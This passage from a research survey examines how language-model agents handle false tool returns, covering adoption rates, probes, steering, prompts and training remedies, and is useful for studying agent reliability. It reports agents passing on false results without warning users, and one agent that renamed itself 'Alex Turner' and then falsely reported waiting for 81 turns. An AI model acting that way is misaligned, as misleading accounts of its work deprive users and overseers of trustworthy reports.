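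The models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues used a language model to search the final reasoning in runs where the agent had adopted a plausible error. The full reasoning is available for two Qwen models.

| Model and tool | Reasoning that mentions a conflict | Reasoning that mentions the correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, search | 49.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3 235B, search | 59.3% | 28.5% |
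| Qwen3 30B, program | 87.9% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, program | 96.0% | 64.2% |

In most of the arithmetic runs where these models gave the false number, they had written the correct one shortly before. They could do the calculation but gave the program's result instead of their own. GPT-5.4 mini and nano mentioned a conflict in 4% to 15% of such runs, but OpenAI supplies only summaries of their reasoning, which may omit other mentions.

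A "conflict" in these figures could be just a remark about rounding or formatting. When people checked a sample of the search runs, they agreed with the automatic label 87.8% of the time, and most of the disagreements were over conflicts that only the language model had found. More importantly, the table covers only runs in which the agent adopted the error. It omits runs in which doubt led the agent to reject the false value, so it can't show how often doubt helps.

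The agents seldom told the user that a result might be wrong. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the final answers that contained a false search or program result also included a warning. Most of the warnings came from Muse Glimmer 30B, which gave one in 53.3% of its search runs. Without that model, the figure is 1.5%. Failing to warn the user is harder to excuse than adopting the false result. An agent may have good reason to prefer a program's result to its own, but if it has noticed that the two disagree, it can say so in one sentence.

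In the experiment with misleading paragraphs, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to fail when its first step contained more hedging, so expressions of doubt don't guarantee better answers either.

A similar gap appears in longer tasks where nobody tampered with the tools. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It changed its own account name to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Two of its observations contained the evidence of what had gone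 wrong.

Most of the errors in this study were the agents' own bad decisions and inventions, so it is more about unused evidence in general than about trust in tools. Some of that evidence may never have reached an agent, because the classification includes a category for evidence that none of them saw. The language model Claude annotated the runs, reading each one once. The sample consists of failures and largely leaves out runs in which an agent noticed an error and recovered, so the 88% is not an estimate of how often agents ignore contradicting evidence.

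### What a probe can show

To look for signs of doubt that might not appear in the model's reasoning text, Yang and colleagues recorded its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) just after the first program output arrived. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to tell correct outputs from corrupted ones. They used only runs in which the agent went on to accept the output, and tested the probe on problems not used in training.

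The probe's AUROC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen corrupted output a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC was 0.997 for Qwen3 30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS 20B and 1.000 for Gemma 4 31B. Even when the models accepted a false number, their activations differed from those after a correct one.

The probe could score just as well by detecting any feature that the corruption leaves behind, so its score does not establish that the models represented the number as false. Multiplying a result by an arbitrary factor can change its sign, size or number of digits, and a network may represent an unusual number of digits without representing that the answer is wrong. The two groups also contained different mixes of problems, because models adopted more false logarithms than false sums, although this difference alone could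 hardly produce a score near 1.

A stricter test would include correct outputs with odd formatting and false ones that look ordinary. If the probe still picked out the false ones, the network probably detected that the number was wrong, perhaps by estimating the answer itself. The experiment tested only three models, all open and of moderate size, and only on arithmetic. A language model can estimate a product from the numbers in the question, but it has no similar way to work out who won an election after its training ended.

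Even a perfect probe would not show whether the model uses the information, as was also true of the recurrent networks whose memories contained the correct belief. To find out, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answer changes. Yang and colleagues tried this as one of several remedies.

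## Training language-model agents to doubt and check

A remedy for wrong tool returns should make the agent adopt fewer false returns without making its answers worse when the returns are correct. An agent can meet the first aim alone by ignoring its tools, and the second alone by accepting every return. Yang and colleagues tested most of their remedies on six of their 14 models. These six answered 94.2% of the factual questions correctly with working search but averaged about 53% without any tool, so giving up search to avoid false returns would greatly reduce their accuracy.

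Suppose a remedy lowers accuracy by A points when returns are correct and raises it by B points when they are false. If all wrong answers are equally bad, the remedy helps overall only when

share of returns that are false > A ÷ (A + B)

A remedy with A close to zero is worth having even if tools seldom fail. If A and B are equal, the remedy helps only when more than half of all tool returns are false.

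### Changing the signal inside the network

Yang and colleagues used steering, which changes a model's activations directly, to test whether the models used the information that the linear probe had picked up. For each model, they calculated the average difference between its activations after false outputs and after correct ones. They then added this difference, multiplied by a factor α, to the activations while the model continued its work. A positive α pushes the model towards the state it is usually in after a false output. The table gives percentages of 100 problems that they had not used to calculate the difference.

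| Model | α | False output: adopted | False output: answered correctly | False output: no usable answer | Correct output: answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 0 | 58 | 23 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.25 | 45 | 29 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 38 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0 | 46 | 28 | 23 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.25 | 42 | 29 | 27 | 99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1 | 31 | 27 | 41 | 87 |
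| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 28 | 17 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.25 | 25 | 7 | 0 | 99 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1 | 23 | 10 | 10 | 24 |

In Qwen3 30B, a small steering push lowered adoption and did no harm when outputs were correct, while an equally small push the other way raised adoption to 86%. This is fair evidence that the signal affects whether Qwen accepts a result. In GPT-OSS 20B, adoption fell about as fast as the number of runs without an answer rose, so steering mostly replaced false answers with no answer. Gemma's adoption stayed between 23% and 31% at every strength tested, even though the probe had separated its activations perfectly. The researchers steered at different layers from the ones they probed, but the result still shows that a perfect probe doesn't guarantee that steering will change adoption.

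### Asking the agent to doubt

A simpler remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Yang and colleagues wrote three:

- "Compare" told the agent to compare the return with what it already knew and with the requirements of the task, and to base its answer on that comparison.
- "Verify" told it to run one substantially different check if the return conflicted with what it knew.
- "Disclose" told it to report conflicting claims to the user and explain which one it had used.

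The table gives the average change for the six models, in percentage points. Before the change, they adopted 75.4% of plausible search errors, 39.0% of replaced claims from the sub-agent and 40.2% of the smaller program errors.

| Prompt | Search: accuracy with correct returns | Search: adoption | Sub-agent: accuracy with correct returns | Sub-agent: adoption | Program: accuracy with correct returns | Program: adoption |
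|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | −3.3 | −5.3 | −4.5 | −9.8 | +0.2 | −9.0 |
| Verify | −0.1 | −4.0 | +1.8 | −4.0 | +0.1 | −9.8 |
| Disclose | −0.9 | −2.9 | −1.8 | −1.0 | +0.1 | −1.6 |

By the break-even rule, Compare is worth using with search only if more than about 38% of searches return false answers. Verify is worth using once that share exceeds about 2%, which supports Yang and colleagues' view that Verify offers the best balance. But agents told to verify still adopted 70.0% of the plausible search errors.

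Nearly all of Compare's loss with search comes from Qwen3 30B, whose accuracy with correct returns fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. No other model lost more than 0.7 points. In runs with false returns, Qwen received the planted answer about 90% of the time with the original prompt, but only 49% of the time (204 of 418) with Compare. It had probably stopped searching for many questions and answered from memory, which is an easy way to avoid false returns.

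The more effective prompt also differed between models. When program outputs were false, Compare lowered GPT-5.4 mini's adoption rate from 48.8% to 23.7%, while Verify lowered it only to 41.3%. For GPT-5.4 nano, Verify lowered the rate from 60.4% to 31.3%, while Compare lowered it only to 53.3%.

The test's design limited what Verify could achieve, because a second search could not find the correct answer. When running programs, however, an agent could have exposed the fault by also printing a sum with a known answer.

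Adoption is also an odd measure for the Disclose prompt, which is meant to make the agent warn the user. An agent that gives the false answer but explains that this answer conflicts with other evidence has done most of what the prompt asks.

### Labelling the source

Another remedy is to tell the agent how reliable a result is. Yang and colleagues attached a label to every false search result and told the agents to consider the label. This is the same test as comparing the ice sensor with and without mud.

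The agents responded slightly to verbal reliability labels. They adopted 70.3% of the false answers labelled "low" reliability and 74.9% of those labelled "high", and all six models adopted more of the answers labelled "high". Numerical labels had a smaller effect. Adoption was 71.5% for a reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% for 0.95, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Labels that named the source as Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X lowered average adoption from 75.4% to between 71.1% and 72.4%, so the choice of source made little difference. When the researchers left out the instruction to consider the labels, none of the labels had a significant average effect.

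These effects are much smaller than proper discounting would produce. When a search contradicts an agent that is right 55% of the time, the odds favour the search by about 16 to 1 at a reliability of 0.95, and the agent by about 11 to 1 at a reliability of 0.10. An agent that took the labels literally would therefore go from nearly always following the search to rarely following it. A weaker response would be justified because the labels came without a definition and an agent that doesn't know the answer may prefer a doubtful one to none, but these reasons hardly justify a response of only two points.

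### Training on false returns

Yang and colleagues also trained three of the models, using artificial search results and questions that did not appear in the test. They compared four methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example runs. One version used 194 successful runs with correct returns. A "recovery" version added 64 runs in which Qwen3 30B had resisted a false return. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used 327 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair were to the same false return, and training made the one that resisted it more likely than the one that adopted it. GRPO, which reinforces attempts that score above the average for the same question, used 452 questions. Each question appeared once with a correct return and once with a corrupted one, and only the correct answer was rewarded.

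The first row gives accuracy with correct returns and the adoption rate before training, in per cent. The other rows give the changes, in percentage points.

| Training | Qwen3 30B: accuracy / adoption | GPT-OSS 20B: accuracy / adoption | Gemma 4 31B: accuracy / adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8 / 83.1 | 94.5 / 68.8 | 95.5 / 67.2 |
| SFT | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
| SFT (recovery) | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
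| DPO | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| GRPO | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

GRPO lowered Qwen's adoption rate from 83.1% to 80.6% and slightly raised the other two models' rates, but the 95% intervals for all three changes include zero. It preserved accuracy and had no clear effect on trust. DPO lowered adoption in every model, but only Qwen's drop is clearly different from zero. If that drop and the accuracy loss under DPO are both real, DPO helps Qwen only when more than about a quarter of its searches return false answers.

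GPT-OSS 20B became more trusting after training on correct returns alone, as might be expected from the agent that had met only good experts. Gemma instead adopted fewer false answers after that training, and seemingly more after training that included resistance. All the training examples came from Qwen, so the other two models were also learning to imitate a different model's writing, which may explain why they lost so much accuracy.

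On-policy distillation, a fifth method, is the clearest example of meeting one aim at the other's expense. A model writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each word. Yang and colleagues trained Gemma 4 12B this way three times, with false returns in 10%, 25% and 80% of the examples. Its adoption rate rose from 79.1% to between 80.6% and 82.2%, but that rate covers only runs in which the model received the false answer, and these fell from 359 of 418 to as few as 91. Across all the questions, the version trained with 80% false returns gave the planted answer in about 18% of runs, compared with 68% before training. However, its accuracy with correct returns fell from 93.1% to 58.6%, not far above the 45.5% it achieves without a tool.

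### Why rewarding correct answers changed so little

GRPO had surprisingly little effect, even though half of its training returns were corrupted. In CoinRun, by comparison, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to change what agents learned. Yang and colleagues' data do not establish why GRPO had so little effect, so the following explanations are hypotheses.

The training may have been too small. It consisted of 226 updates to a small set of added weights, with one run per model. Yang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the scales they tested. The before-and-after comparison for Qwen is also less reliable because the figures come from runs with different settings for handling long contexts.

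The reward may have given the agent little to learn from, because GRPO provides no learning signal on a question when every attempt fails. Training used four attempts per question. If each attempt independently had a 0.2 probability of resisting a false return, all four would fail 41% of the time. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in agents that solve visual puzzles. After 50 GRPO updates, between 19% and 53% of the groups of attempts gave no learning signal, depending on the model.

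The model may have learned the wrong lesson from the training errors. Only 113 of the 904 training examples contained the kind of error used in the test, a plausible false answer that all the relevant results supported. Another 226 contained unrelated or invented answers, which a model can reject because they look odd. In the last 113 corrupted examples, one search result gave a false answer and the other four gave the correct one. A model can solve these by following the majority, but that habit does harm when all the results give the same false answer.

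The reward may also have given the model no reason to doubt when it didn't know the answer, because adopting the false answer and admitting ignorance both received zero reward. In the formula ε × L, ε was high but L was zero on those questions. An experiment could test this by giving some credit for an honest "I don't know" or by penalizing confidence in wrong answers.

### Making false confidence costly

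In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried the second approach without planting false returns. They trained search agents to state a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer and rewarded both the answer and the confidence.

Xuan and colleagues began with a pilot study of Qwen2.5-3B, which compared the model without tools, with tools, and after reinforcement learning to use them. On the HotpotQA questions that all three versions got wrong, average confidence rose from 0.859 without tools to 0.967 after training with search. On school maths competition problems, it fell from 0.971 to 0.890 after training with a code interpreter. They suggest that this is because a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it is right, while a faulty program often produces an error message. The pilot used only one small model, and it tested the two tools on different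 tasks, so the difference in confidence could come from the tasks rather than the tools. The explanation also doesn't cover programs that run normally but print a wrong number, since these produce no error message.

A natural way to reward calibration is to subtract the squared error of the confidence. With q for the confidence as a fraction,

reward = 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

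If the chance of being right is p, the best confidence to state is p, and the average reward is then p². This gives a weak incentive to improve when p is low, since going from no chance to a 20% chance raises the average reward by only 0.04. The 3-billion-parameter model trained this way became well calibrated, but its accuracy on Natural Questions was 22.3%, compared with 43.1% for ordinary search training. A model that gives bad answers can still be perfectly calibrated if its stated confidence is just as low as its accuracy, so calibration needs the same double test as resistance to false returns.

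The researchers' own reward keeps right and wrong answers apart:

reward = 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²) if the answer is right, and −β₂ × q² if it is wrong

A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If the weights β₁ and β₂ are equal, the best confidence to state is still p. The results below are for 1,000 factual questions from a benchmark not used in training. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one.

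| Model | Accuracy, ordinary → new reward | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 34.8% → 36.6% | 0.610 → 0.192 | 0.702 → 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.7% → 40.9% | 0.441 → 0.150 | 0.776 → 0.837 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42.2% → 41.8% | 0.287 → 0.106 | 0.874 → 0.929 |

Much of the drop in calibration error could come from the models stating less confidence in every answer, but the higher AUROC shows that they also became somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

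Xuan and colleagues then replaced the local search engine, which covers a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, with live web search. They describe this as a noisy setting and report that the better calibration carried over, with accuracy almost unchanged. But live search was a much better source for these questions. Ordinary agents got 70% to 85% of them right with live search, compared with 35% to 42% with the Wikipedia copy. The test shows that better calibration can carry over to a different search engine, but not whether confidence would fall after a plausible false result.

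If it did, the benefit would go mainly to the user. Agents almost never warned about the false results they passed on, and a stated confidence of 30% would serve as a warning even when the agent had no better answer.

### Rewarding evidence instead of luck

An agent may also doubt its answer, say so, and give it anyway. Sin and colleagues study this in puzzles where the agent has to gather evidence before it answers. In one, a red cylinder is under one of four cups and the agent lifts one cup at a time. Before each action, the agent writes which answers it still considers possible. When the evidence was insufficient and the untrained models had written that several answers were possible, they answered anyway on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the task.

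Ordinary reward encourages guessing, because a lucky guess earns as much as an answer based on evidence. Sin and colleagues instead use the simulator's rules to calculate the exact belief that the evidence supports at each step. A "teacher" works out the best actions from that belief, and the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would choose the agent's action. Suppose the agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding the cylinder. Lifting either remaining cup earns 0, and naming cup 4 earns −7.42, even if the cylinder is there.

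The method, reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs, was tested on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of tasks, two of which did not appear in training. The untrained models averaged 25.6% accuracy over the nine combinations of model and task set.

| Method | Average change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|
| Writing down the possible answers, no training | +3.8 |
| GRPO, rewarded for the final answer | −1.0 |
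| PPO, rewarded for the final answer | −5.1 |
| PPO, with a language model that also judges the stated beliefs | +7.9 |
| Verifiable beliefs | +17.1 |

The judge in the fourth row knows the hidden answer, so it can reward a belief that is true by luck.

The trained agents succeeded mainly because they gathered more evidence before answering. When the evidence was insufficient and their written belief named several answers, they answered on at most 2.2% of turns. Their written beliefs were not consistently more accurate than before training, their individual steps were about as informative, and their answers were no better when given the same amount of evidence. For the one model tested, rewarding only the written belief left accuracy unchanged on the training games and lowered it on the other two sets.

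This result is encouraging for agents like those that wrote down the right sum and then reported the program's wrong one, because it shows that reward can bring actions into line with stated doubts. But the observations in Sin and colleagues' tasks are deterministic, and the calculated belief rules out every answer that conflicts with any observation. So the agents learn to wait for enough evidence but have no reason to question it.

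The agents often misread the images, so learning to doubt and check their readings could have helped them. In the tabletop games, when a trained agent answered wrongly despite having enough evidence, its written belief had already ruled out the true answer in 85% to 97% of cases. A second look might have caught the mistake, but the reward is calculated as if the agent had read the image correctly the first time.

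The method could in principle handle unreliable observations, because its belief formula includes the probability of each observation. In the tiger problem, the teacher would listen again until the evidence favoured one door strongly enough. However, the designer would have to supply the accuracy of the agent's hearing, and there is no such figure for web search, nor a complete list of possible answers.

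### Putting the check outside the model

Some checks don't require the agent to learn anything. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026), ordinary software checks the result of an action before the agent's system can repeat it. This matters when a tool reports a timeout even though the action succeeded. Without the check, an agent that sends a welcome message, sees a timeout and tries again would send the customer two messages.

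The software checks whether the intended change has happened, for example whether the customer's record is now active. It repeats the action only if the change has not happened. A database can take time to show a change, so if the result is unclear, the software waits and checks again. Each request also includes a key, so a server that supports such keys can recognize a repeat and ignore it.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested this with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated office tasks with three levels of faults. They report significantly fewer duplicate actions with the software and about the same success rate. The comparison favours the software because they prompted the ordinary agent to retry without checking. An agent prompted to check first might have duplicated fewer actions.

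An engineer has to write the check for each task, but once it exists it works regardless of how much the model trusts its tools. It only suits actions that leave a record, so it doesn't help with a false claim on a web page. It also depends on which readings the engineer decides to doubt. As published, the procedure checks the record only after an ambiguous response and accepts a report of success immediately. It can therefore miss partial success, a fault the researchers list, in which a tool may report success after completing only part of the work.
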